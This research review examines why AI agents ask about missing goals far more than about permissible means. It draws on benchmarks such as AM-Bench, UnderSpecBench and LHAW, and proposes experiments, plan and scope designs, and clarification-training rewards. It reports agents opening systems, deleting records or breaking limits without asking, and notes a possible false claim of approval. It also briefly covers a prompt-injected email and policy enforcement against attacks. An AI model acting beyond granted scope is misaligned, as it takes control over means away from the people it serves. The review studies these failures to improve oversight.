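The best-supported explanation is that agents mostly ask when they can't continue, and a missing limit on means seldom stops them. There is also good evidence that agents hold back when they can see a conflict and go ahead when nothing signals one, though most of this evidence comes from tasks where the agent had to decide which record to change. The other explanations, which concern training, the meaning of silence and the role of the harness, are plausible but largely untested, and several could be true at once.

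### A missing limit doesn't stop the work

Agents may ask mainly when they are stuck, which would lead them to ask about goals more often than limits even if they have no particular reluctance to ask about permission. An agent can't finish a sales report if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish one without being told to avoid the payroll database. If this explanation is right, any gap that blocks the work will prompt questions, whether it concerns goals or limits.

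AM-Bench allows a rough check because it also includes tasks with missing context, such as which sales file is authoritative. Huang and colleagues report how often GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness did not take the final action the task required.

| What was wrong with the request | Runs without the final action | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 71.7% | 41.0% |
| Context missing | 37.7% | 10.4% |
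| Goal ambiguous | 26.1% | 7.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Constraints missing | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Both columns fall in the same order. Across all 20 pairings of model and harness, whenever one of the six conditions has a lower completion rate than another, it also has a higher ask rate. This is partly automatic, because an agent that stops to ask takes no final action. But the missing goal did stop the agent more often, since at least 30% of the runs with a missing goal must have stopped without a question, compared with at most 3% of those with missing constraints.

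LHAW provides similar evidence. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy. The model asked 0.99 questions per run when the user was waiting and the missing information was of a kind that made agents fail. It asked 0.22 when the user was busy and agents could usually fill in the missing information themselves. The other combinations fell in between.

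Agents also ask about access when the lack of it blocks them, as Anthropic's records of Claude Code's stops show.

The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain. In AM-Bench, the gaps that stop the work are also the easiest to notice, so agents may ask about them because they are obvious.

### An unstated rule gives the agent nothing to choose between

Ji and colleagues attribute the questions agents ask in UnderSpecBench to what the agents can see. If a developer says to delete the old branch, the agent can list the branches and ask which one. A vague intention gives it nothing as specific to ask about, and a large blast radius signals danger without identifying a missing fact. By extension, if nobody has mentioned a rule, the agent has no candidates to ask about. If this is right, showing agents a list of possible limits should make them ask about limits more often.

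Ji and colleagues inferred this from the ask rates and didn't test it separately. Their scale for vague intent also changes two things at once, removing information while adding hints of a production system. Applying the idea to permission raises a further problem, because the possible answers are always "yes" and "no". An agent that suspects a limit can easily ask about it, so the difficulty must lie in suspecting one.

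Agents can also be more likely to guess when they see several possible answers. The vague goals in AM-Bench left several deliverables open, such as a preview or a final submission, yet agents asked less than half as often as when the goal was missing. On the 27 tasks where Huang and colleagues could measure it, GLM-5.3 in Codex used a tool meant for a different goal in 72.8% of runs with a vague goal. Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks when they deleted a detail from the request and 19.2% when they replaced it with vague wording. They suggest that agents make confident assumptions when the wording is vague but recognise a deletion more easily.

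*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of visibility directly. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match. The experiment varied only what the search returned to the agent. It covered 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra). The table shows how often agents carried out the irreversible action.

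| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The researchers controlled the search results, so the difference in behavior between agents shown a count and agents shown a full list was caused by what they could see. Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. More reasoning helped one of them, gpt-oss-120b. At high effort, it looked up the second record in over 90% of runs, compared with under 10% at low effort, and rarely acted on the wrong assumption.

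When a search counted a second record, the newest models always looked it up and then never acted. When nothing indicated a second record, they nearly always went ahead. An agent is in much the same position when a limit on means appears nowhere in the request or the tools. But the study's tasks concern the target, and it measured whether agents acted rather than whether they asked.

A second set of tasks comes closer to the question of permission. A user asks the agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account, and the record shows that she is still assigned to a project. It is clear which account the user means, but not whether the user would still want it deactivated. In tasks like this, 27 earlier agents acted about as often when the record listed such attachments (69% of runs) as when it gave only their number (67%). When the user had said there were none, the agents acted in only 28% of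 runs.

The agents could evidently check the user's statement against the record. A manager who says nothing about payroll data gives them no statement to check. So displaying possible limits might help less than Ji and colleagues' explanation implies, and stating the requester's assumptions might help more.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any agent can do. Take two situations, one in which a second record exists and one in which it doesn't. Let *P₁* and *P₂* be the agent's chances of acting before it asks anything. Then

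|*P₁* − *P₂*| ≤ *D*,

where *D* is the total-variation distance between what the agent would read in the two situations. It is 0 if the agent would read the same things in both and 1 if what it reads always tells them apart.

The same reasoning applies to a hidden ban. If nothing the agent can read depends on whether the manager would forbid the payroll database, *D* is 0, and no agent can ask only when she would forbid it. It could ask every time, including when she wouldn't mind. In such cases, a low ask rate shows how readily the agent asks in general, not how well it recognises limits.

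### Training may reward only finished tasks

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the score depends only on finishing the task, asking about the goal can raise it, while asking about permission can do so only if the answer changes the result. Asking about permission may also use up time or turns. Ji and colleagues argue that this kind of reward selects for a bias towards action.

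Test results from AM-Bench show how much more incentive agents could have to ask about goals than about limits. Supplying a missing goal raises completion from 13.8% to 77.0%, while supplying missing limits lowers it slightly, from 77.5% to 77.0%. An agent scored on completion alone would therefore gain nothing by asking about limits, even if asking carried no penalty. If the score also required compliance, supplying the limits would raise it by 76.5 points, compared with 64.0 for supplying the goal.

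These figures illustrate the incentive, but they don't show how developers score agents in training. AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench tested finished models without varying their training, and Ji and colleagues didn't measure the effect they describe.

Agents in AM-Bench could finish their tasks without the restricted tools, so their good compliance with stated limits is at most weak evidence against this explanation. Training may also reward agents both for finishing and for following written instructions, in which case unstated limits would still have no effect on the score. All of this is conjecture until someone compares copies of the same model trained with different scoring.

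### Clarification tasks rarely reward questions about permission

Developers could train agents to ask by giving them tasks with known gaps and a simulated user who can fill them. Pu and colleagues built LHAW as a test, but they also plan to train models for such situations. What a model learned about permission would depend partly on how the simulated user handled questions the researchers didn't expect.

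LHAW favours gaps that make the task fail and has no category for access or approval. Its simulated user answers questions about the removed details and tells the agent to use its best judgment about anything else. For the MCP-Atlas tasks, the simulated user knows only what was in the original request and says it is unsure or can't remember when asked about anything else.

The simulated user in AppWorld-UL works from a list of expected questions. Chen and colleagues allow it to answer questions that aren't on the list with replies such as "Please decide it yourself". If the agent asks about logging in and the list doesn't cover that question, the user tells the agent to find the answer with the tools it has.

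Suppose an agent in training asks such a user whether it may open the payroll database. The list doesn't mention payroll, so the user tells the agent to decide for itself. The agent has used a turn and learned nothing that could improve its score, and it could fairly take the reply as permission. By contrast, a question about which quarter the report should cover gets a precise answer and can turn a failure into a success.

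Over many such tasks, training would make questions about permission rarer if it penalized each turn. Without that penalty, training wouldn't directly discourage these questions, but it wouldn't encourage them either.

Two other details of LHAW could have a similar effect if developers used them in training. An automatic reviewer looks for unnecessary questions, which under its instructions include any question about information the researchers hadn't removed. That would include the payroll question, although the detailed criterion covers only questions about information already in the request. The prompt about the busy user also tells the agent to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and a report based on forbidden data can have no factual errors.

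However, Chen and colleagues chose not to penalise extra questions, because some are reasonable. Their benchmark also includes tasks that require the agent to get confirmation. Training on it might make agents more willing to ask about everything, including permission. Neither group trained a model on its tasks, so neither study shows that such data discourages questions about permission. The studies also don't show that the agents in AM-Bench had learned from tasks of this kind.

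### Agents may treat silence as permission

An agent might think about the payroll database and conclude that the manager would have mentioned any objection. This would explain why agents rarely ask about a missing limit but usually obey a stated one. In Yang and colleagues' study, for instance, agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions once the rules were explicit. But an agent that never considered whose files it was deleting would behave the same way.

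*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) found a similar contrast when agents had to check the free disk space on a server. Every agent finished the check when the server showed no notice and stopped when a notice denied access. When the researchers also added a statement that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o, by now an old model, stopped in only 20% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still stopped every time. These agents clearly responded to a visible ban, but the runs without a notice are weaker evidence because nothing forbade the check.

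Zhao and colleagues found a more useful clue by adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search counted a second matching record, the instruction cut the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. This suggests that the agents had not already been treating unmentioned actions as off limits. However, the instruction also made them act less when only one record matched, so it may have made them more cautious about everything.

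Treating silence as permission can be sensible if requesters usually mention their limits. Suppose a manager has a relevant limit in 20% of tasks and states it four times out of five. When she says nothing, the chance that she has one is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

If she states it only one time in five, the chance is about 17%. An agent that learned from careful instructions could therefore infer too much from a busy manager's silence.

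AM-Bench can't settle whether agents reason this way, because at least one of its requests that leave out a limit also encourages the agent to violate it.

### Agents may leave permission to the harness

A model that has learned to expect the harness to block risky commands, or to ask the user about them, might propose any useful action and rely on those checks to settle whether it is permitted. If so, we would expect the model to ask more often when it learns that the checks are off.

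There is little evidence that agents ask less about means because they rely on the harness to stop impermissible actions. In UnderSpecBench and in AM-Bench's Codex runs, the harness didn't ask for approval, but it is unclear whether the models could tell. Of the four AM-Bench harnesses, NullClaw restricted agents to their workspace, yet its agents asked about both goals and limits at the highest rate. If agents relied on restrictive harnesses, we would expect them to ask less in NullClaw, though the harnesses differ in many other ways. Such reliance would also be risky, because the automatic checkers in Yang and colleagues' study approved most out-of-scope actions.

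Several of these explanations overlap. Agents may learn to ask only when they are stuck because training rewards only finished tasks, and simulated users who deflect questions about permission would strengthen the habit. An agent that sees no sign of a limit, one that takes silence for consent, and one that trusts the harness would all open the payroll database without asking, and their action logs could be identical.

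### Is the difference partly reasonable?

Agents can infer many unstated limits, such as not publishing the payroll, but they may have no way to guess which quarter a report should cover. Asking more about goals than about means could therefore be a sensible use of the requester's attention.

LHAW reports that models solved 90–100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with "benign" gaps without being able to ask anyone. This shows that agents can guess many missing details, but because the "benign" label depends only on the result, it doesn't show that they can guess the limits on how to do a task.

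Agents in AM-Bench often broke the ambiguous bans, so correct inference can't explain most of the cases where they didn't ask. Some limits also depend on the person. Participants in Yan's simulated day disagreed about bank transactions, for example, and an agent couldn't work out from general norms which of them would object.

Asking less about means is therefore reasonable for limits that nearly everyone shares, but much less so for limits that vary between requesters. Researchers could test whether agents make this distinction by asking a group of people which actions they would allow, then comparing how often agents ask about the actions people agree on and the ones they dispute. A sensible agent would ask mostly about the disputed ones.

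### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most useful first experiment would separate two things that AM-Bench changes together: what the gap concerns and whether it stops the work. With the sales report, the four versions could be:

| Gap | The work can continue | The work stops |
|---|---|---|
| Target: which quarter? | The template fills in the current quarter | The reporting tool requires a quarter |
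| Means: may the agent use payroll data? | The database opens immediately | The database requires the name of whoever approved access |

A simulated manager would answer questions in every version. If agents ask because they are stuck, they should ask much more in the right-hand column, with little difference between the rows. If they still ask less about payroll when both gaps stop the work, there must be something about permission itself that discourages them. (An agent might simply enter the manager's name, and researchers should record this as a false claim of approval.)

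To test visibility, researchers could vary what the database shows, as Zhao and colleagues did with records. It could show no warning, a general warning that some data may be restricted, or a list of the restricted tables and who can approve access to each. Each version would need a control in which the manager allows everything. Without that control, an agent that asks about every database would seem very good at spotting limits. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a general note made the newest models hold back even when only one record existed.

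Giving agents three versions of the same request could test how they interpret silence about means. The first would say "Use anything I haven't ruled out", the second would say "Check before using anything I haven't mentioned", and the third would say neither. If agents treat silence as permission, they should behave about the same in the first and third versions.

Researchers could also copy a run just before the agent opens the database and ask the copy whether the manager would allow that. A confident "yes" would suggest a mistaken belief about permission. If the copy is unsure but the original goes ahead, the cause is more likely a reluctance to ask or reliance on the harness. The question itself might create the doubt, so this test can't show that the original run had considered permission.

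*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents stay within the scope a user granted when nothing enforces that scope. Researchers could adapt it to test whether agents ask less about means because they rely on the harness to stop them. They would keep the software the same in every run, but tell the agent in half of the runs that a checker blocks forbidden actions and in the other half that there is no checker. If agents do rely on the harness, they should ask more when they believe there is no checker.

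Testing the explanations based on training requires new training runs. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, scoring some on completion alone and others on completion and compliance. Within each group, half would practise with a simulated user who deflects unexpected questions about permission, and half with one who answers them from a written list. Testing the copies on new tasks would then show whether practising with the deflecting user makes the model ask about permission less often than before training, or just doesn't make it ask more.

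## How can an agent be prompted or equipped to ask about means?

Developers can make an agent ask several times as many questions by changing its harness or instructions, without retraining the model. In AM-Bench, though, the harness that produced the most questions did so mainly when the request lacked a goal or context, and much less when it lacked limits. An agent can bring out an unstated limit more directly by showing the requester what it intends to use. The evidence for this is thin and comes mostly from research on security and on how people review plans.

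### The same model in a different harness

In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex has a dedicated tool for questions, which makes asking an obvious option, but they didn't test this by adding or removing the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate differed much less, from 44.5% in Claude Code to 38.3% in OpenCode.

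According to Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini replaced questions with dry runs in OpenCode. In a dry run, the agent reports what it would do and stops. But dry runs account for only about 7 points of the 21-point drop in questions. The agent also went ahead more often in OpenCode, in 57.5% of runs compared with 48.1%, which accounts for another 9 points.

The agent asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, but it didn't commit fewer violations. It changed the wrong object or exceeded its scope in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. It did exactly the right thing in only 15.5% of runs in Codex, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode, so the extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions more than harmful ones. Some of those questions might have led to correct actions if someone had been there to answer them.

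AM-Bench gives more detail on which gaps prompt questions. Across the six flawed versions of each request, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. The ask rates below are averages over the five models, calculated from Huang and colleagues' figures for each pairing.

| Harness | Goal ambiguous | Goal missing | Constraints ambiguous | Constraints missing |
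|---|---|---|---|---|
| NullClaw | 25.4% | 51.8% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Codex | 9.4% | 24.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| NanoBot | 9.7% | 30.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| OpenClaw | 8.0% | 20.8% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

NullClaw led the average of the others by 26.6 points when the goal was missing and by 10.1 when constraints were missing. Subtracting its 6.3-point lead on complete requests leaves about 20 points for goals and 4 for constraints. Even those 4 points may have helped little, since nearly every run with such a question also contained a breach.

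The effect also depends on the model. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek v4 Pro asked in 25.7% of runs in NullClaw and never in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 0.7% of runs in NullClaw and 9.7% in OpenClaw. A developer can't assume that a harness that leads one model to ask questions will do the same for another.

### Telling the agent to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how far instructions alone can change this. GPT-4o shortened 500 real software issues, removing much of the detail. Six models, all old by now, worked on the issues in OpenHands, and a simulated user with the full issue answered their questions.

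The models almost never interacted without an instruction to do so. The researchers then tried three instructions, ranging in strength from telling the agent it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked about incomplete issues (mildest → strongest) | Asked about complete issues (mildest → strongest) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% → 82% | 8% → 3% |
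| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% → 90% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% → 34% | 0% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% → 94% | 46% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% → 6% | 30% → 4% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved at both. Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, and DeepSeek asked fewer questions the more the instruction encouraged them.

When the instructions required interaction, the answers helped all six models solve significantly more of the incomplete issues, with a relative gain of up to 74%. They still solved fewer than they did with the complete issues. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of that level, and Sonnet 4 reached 61%.

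All the missing information concerned the software issue, so these results don't show that the same instructions would lead agents to ask about permission. If an agent had asked whether it could use a certain system, the simulated user would probably have replied that it didn't have that information. The researchers also looked at only the first three turns when measuring whether agents noticed a gap, but an agent may not find a restricted database until much later.

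The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find out themselves, which worked well. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and learned nearly as much. But this habit could be risky when the question is which means are permissible, because an agent that opens the payroll database to see whether it contains commissions has already taken the step it should have asked about. A safer instruction would let the agent look at names, owners and access rules, and require it to ask before opening the contents.

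### Reporting uncertainty at every step

A general instruction to ask leaves the agent to decide when it is unsure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, made the agent report its uncertainty before each action. It gives two numbers between 0 and 1:

- *u*, request uncertainty, is how incomplete the user's goal is. At 0 the goal settles everything, and at 1 critical details are missing.
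- *c*, action confidence, is how likely the chosen action is to bring the task closer to completion.

If *u* ≥ 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. Otherwise it carries out the action. It also explains both numbers in words, and the explanations stay in its context for later steps.

An agent can have low confidence for different reasons, and it is useful to separate them. A shopping agent may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts or because the user never gave a size. Only the second case calls for a question.

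Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, with half the requests deliberately incomplete. The measure was F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most incomplete requests and few complete ones. Compared with agents that reported a single confidence score, average F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks. Results varied a lot between models, and GPT-5.1 still asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests.

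Neither number measures permission. If the sales manager has specified the quarter, the regions and the format, *u* is close to 0. The payroll database contains the commissions the report needs, so *c* is close to 1. The agent would report both numbers accurately and open the database without asking.

An agent could fill this gap by estimating a third number, the chance *p* that the requester would forbid the next action. A threshold of 0.5 for asking would be far too high, since asking was already the best option in the earlier comparison when *p* was about 1%. Matsnev's results don't show whether models could estimate *p*. The models consistently overrated their chances of success, so they might also overrate their chances of approval.

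Extra reports can also make agents less successful. Across all the tasks and models, average success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the two. For GPT-5.1 on simulations of real websites, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete. A harness could limit this by requesting *p* only when the agent is about to use a system for the first time or change something it can't restore.

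### Four ways to get the limit from someone

Asking is useful only if someone supplies the missing limit. Four designs do this in different ways.

| Design | Who supplies the missing limit | When |
|---|---|---|
| Question tool | The requester, in reply to the agent | Whenever the agent calls the tool |
| Plan approval | The requester, by objecting to a step | Before work begins |
| Drafted scope statement | The agent proposes it and the requester corrects it | Before work begins, and again if the agent needs something new |
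| Generated policy | A language model, within any limits an administrator has set | Before work begins, with amendments later |

### A question tool

A question tool helps only if the agent first notices that something is unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest adding checks in the harness as a backup. One would require confirmation, in a fixed format, before irreversible or broad actions. Another would reject an empty final message or a vague dry run, so that the agent can't end the task without acting or asking.

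Huang and colleagues add the useful principle that harness builders shouldn't treat an agent's ability to take a step as evidence that it has permission. They recommend letting the agent ask about a specific permission before taking any action that depends on it. They haven't tested this recommendation, and Ji and colleagues haven't tested their checks either.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a harness that prompts the agent to review a plan for ambiguities after reading it and before carrying it out. If an important choice is still open, the agent asks before doing the work that depends on it. To catch limits on means, the prompt would need to mention them explicitly. An agent that looks only for ambiguity could accept a plan that clearly tells it to query the payroll database, even if it isn't permitted to do so.

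### Showing a plan for approval

A plan can reveal a method the requester might not have thought to forbid. If step four reads "take commissions from the payroll database", the manager can object before the agent opens anything. But this works only if the plan mentions the database and the manager reads that far.

For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed them, set themselves a time limit or approved them without close review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the finished code line by line. Checking the finished work may be a sensible way to see whether the agent met the target, but it comes too late to stop the agent from using a forbidden method.

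Some limits are also hard for anyone to spot in a plan. One participant described a plan that relied on a connection the network didn't allow, a fact recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only in "someone's head".

Felder and colleagues cite an earlier system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't show that users read carelessly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, warns that people can wrongly trust a plan because it seems plausible, and that participants may have overlooked wrong steps that looked convincing.

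A better layout of the agent's plan seems to help developers review it. Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides a plan into parts, lists the agent's assumptions, and lets the developer challenge or edit each one. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes in Claude Code and Codex. With the tool, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and they reported more control, though reviewing took longer. The researchers didn't plant forbidden methods in the plans, so we don't know whether the tool would have helped developers catch more of them.

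Approving a plan doesn't bind the agent to it either. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they were given. A plan that leaves out the payroll database is weak protection if the agent can still open it when another source fails.

### Drafting the scope for the requester to correct

The agent could draft a scope statement instead of listing steps. For the sales report, it might write: "I'll use the sales folder and the sales system, with my own account. I won't open payroll, use anyone else's login or send any emails, so I'll leave the commissions blank." The manager can then strike out a limit or add one.

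This gives people a specific case to consider, so it could suit those who prefer to decide case by case, as most participants in Yan's simulated day did. Scope statements also worked very well in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but those statements came from an answer key, and an agent would have to guess them.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, gives some idea of how often the guess would be wrong. Models read descriptions of 100 tasks at a fictional company and predicted which permissions each one needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and left out a necessary one in 11%. A much smaller model trained for the job granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks and left out necessary ones in 21%. The correct answers came from a company policy, not from individual requesters,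 and newer models may do better.

If the draft is too narrow, the agent soon runs into the limit and has to ask, but if it is too broad, nothing stops the agent unless the requester notices the extra permission when reading it. The draft can also leave things out. An agent that never considers payroll won't mention it, and might later use it without permission. The draft should therefore end with a rule that the agent must ask before using anything not on the list.

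### Generating a policy and enforcing it

The harness can also turn the scope into rules that software enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a system called Conseca that does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request and some trusted information, such as the user's folder names and email addresses.
2. It writes a rule for each tool, with a reason in plain language. When organising files, for example, the agent may delete only temporary ones.
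3. The user can review the rules, if the developer has chosen to include this step.
4. Ordinary code checks every action against the rules. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else or ask the user.

The third step makes this close to a drafted scope statement, but the experiments measured completed tasks and blocked actions. They did not test whether users notice a bad rule.

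On 20 file and email tasks, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now a very old model, completed 12.0 on average with Conseca's policies and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under one that banned every change. Unlike the fixed policy that banned only deletion, Conseca stopped the agent from obeying an email that told it to forward security messages, except when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

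An enforced rule can still be wrong. In one example, the user wants replies to urgent work emails, and the generated rule allows a reply only if its subject line contains the word "urgent". The user didn't ask for that restriction, and it would block good replies. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise treats deciding what the policy should contain as an unsolved problem, and proposes assistants that ask users about gaps in their requests.

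Some permissions depend on information the agent doesn't have at the start. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a user wants an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice, but the payee and amount are only in the email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) makes the general point that the access a task needs can change as new subgoals emerge during the work. A fixed policy written in advance therefore has to be either too broad or too narrow.

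*Trident* uses rules that leave some details to be filled in later. For example, before the agent reads an email, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an approved supplier. The harness later fills in the account number from the company's supplier records, so a false one in the email has no effect. For anything else, the user must approve a single action or confirm a change to the policy, but neither the approval nor the change can override the administrator's rules. Depending on the model, agents completed 54–74% of 45 tasks that relied on outside data, some of it planted by an attacker. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the requests for approval.

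These results concern attacks, in which someone tries to get around limits stated in the policy. A manager's unstated objection to using payroll data is a different problem, because the software will always allow access to the payroll database if the generated policy does.

### One question for a vague clean-up

The developer from earlier needs to free fifty gigabytes on a shared store and tells an agent to clear out the old experiment artifacts. The developer doesn't say whose files the agent may delete, whether production is included, or whether deletion can be permanent.

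The agent can start by listing names, owners, locations and sizes, without opening any files. Suppose it finds 30 GB of the developer's own artifacts in the development environment, 15 GB of the developer's in production, and 25 GB that belongs to colleagues. The request clearly covers the first group. The agent can then put everything still in doubt into one message:

> I'll remove your old artifacts from development (30 GB) and keep copies on your backup drive for 30 days. That leaves us 20 GB short. May I also (a) remove your artifacts from production (15 GB), (b) ask your colleagues whether I can remove theirs (25 GB), or (c) delete files without keeping copies?

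This covers environment, ownership and reversibility, and the developer doesn't need to know the commands involved. It also avoids asking the developer for a permission that only the colleagues can give, since option (b) allows the agent to contact them but not to delete their files.

A bare "yes" would be ambiguous, so the harness should show the three options as separate checkboxes, all initially unchecked. A developer who clicks through without reading then leaves the agent with the narrowest limits, whereas a careless click on an ordinary approval prompt lets the action through. The drawback is that the agent may not free enough space and will have to report the shortfall.

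If the developer ticks only (a), the harness can record the answer as a scope statement: delete only this developer's old experiment artifacts, in development or production, and keep a copy of each for 30 days. The harness can also enforce this rule in software and restore the rule to the agent's context after every summary. The studies above test parts of this arrangement separately, but not the whole sequence.

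The message can still miss a limit. For example, some of the old artifacts might be evidence in an audit, which a question about owners, environments and copies wouldn't reveal. A free-text box labelled "Anything I should leave alone?" would let the developer mention it.

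## How could asking about means be trained?

Researchers can already train a model to ask when a request is unclear. Their methods reward a question by how much the reply helps the model reach the correct answer, so a question about permissible means would receive little or no reward. To encourage such questions, the reward would also have to depend on how the agent reached its result. No published study seems to have tried this for limits the requester left unstated, although a few have trained agents to use less access or to get approval for certain actions.

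### How researchers train clarification now

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method for training models that answer questions about tables and texts. It also describes two earlier methods. STaR-GATE, from 2024, has a model practise clarifying conversations and then trains it on the ones that ended well. ACT, from 2025, trains a model on comparisons between a better and a worse choice, such as asking or answering straight away. Neither method scores a question by what the reply revealed.

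In one of the CIGAsk tasks, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can think, ask a question or answer. GPT-4o plays the user and has a note of which year the user means. The score for each attempt is

score = *A* + 0.3 × *IG* + *b*

*A* is the accuracy of the final answer, measured from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. *IG*, the information gain, applies to each question and measures how much the user's reply helps:

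*IG* = log *P*(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(*y* | conversation without it)

Here *y* is the correct answer, and *P* is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives it. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raised that probability from 20% to 80%, *IG* would be log 4, or about 1.39, and the question would earn 0.42. The researchers limit *IG* to between −0.5 and 2. They use a fixed copy so that the measure doesn't drift as the model learns. When the changing model did the scoring, final accuracy was 0.607 instead of 0.795.

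The last term, *b*, depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous:

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and showed it about 1,300 sample conversations. It still never asked anything. They then ran up to 300 steps of reinforcement learning on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports in which about 16% of the queries are ambiguous. Repeating the training with parts of the reward removed gave these results:

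| Reward | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding accuracy alone hardly taught the model to ask, even though asking could lead it to the right answer. The bonus taught it when to ask, and information gain mostly made the questions more useful. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task might therefore learn to ask very little, even about the target. Each version ran only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

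Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools. They trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle customer-service tasks. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(*G* | *x*, question, reply) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

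where *G* is a written statement of the user's goal, *L* is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), and *x* is everything that has happened so far. Silence scores 0.

The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 runs of retail tasks and tested it with five agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained clarifier several times larger, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%.

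This design asks about permission too late, because the clarifier produces a question only after a tool has returned its result. That is early enough to ask which order a customer wants to return, but an agent that needed permission to open the payroll database would already have opened it.

### Why a permission question earns almost nothing

Suppose the commissions for the sales report are in both the payroll database and an approved export in the sales folder. The figures are identical, so the correct report is the same whichever source the agent uses and whether or not the manager would allow it to open payroll.

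We can score some possible runs with the CIGAsk formula, using the made-up probabilities from above. (Adding the terms up is a simplification, since the real method normalises the information-gain reward separately.)

| What the request leaves out | What the agent does | *A* | 0.3 × *IG* | *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarter | Asks which quarter | 1 | 0.42 | +0.3 | 1.72 |
| The quarter | Guesses wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
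| Whether payroll is allowed | Asks, then uses the export | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Whether payroll is allowed | Opens payroll without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether payroll is allowed | Uses the export without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The manager's reply about payroll doesn't make the correct report any more likely, so *IG* is 0. Only one report fits the request, so a labeller would probably mark the request as clear, in which case the agent loses 0.3 for asking. The reward is also the same whether the agent opens payroll or uses the export.

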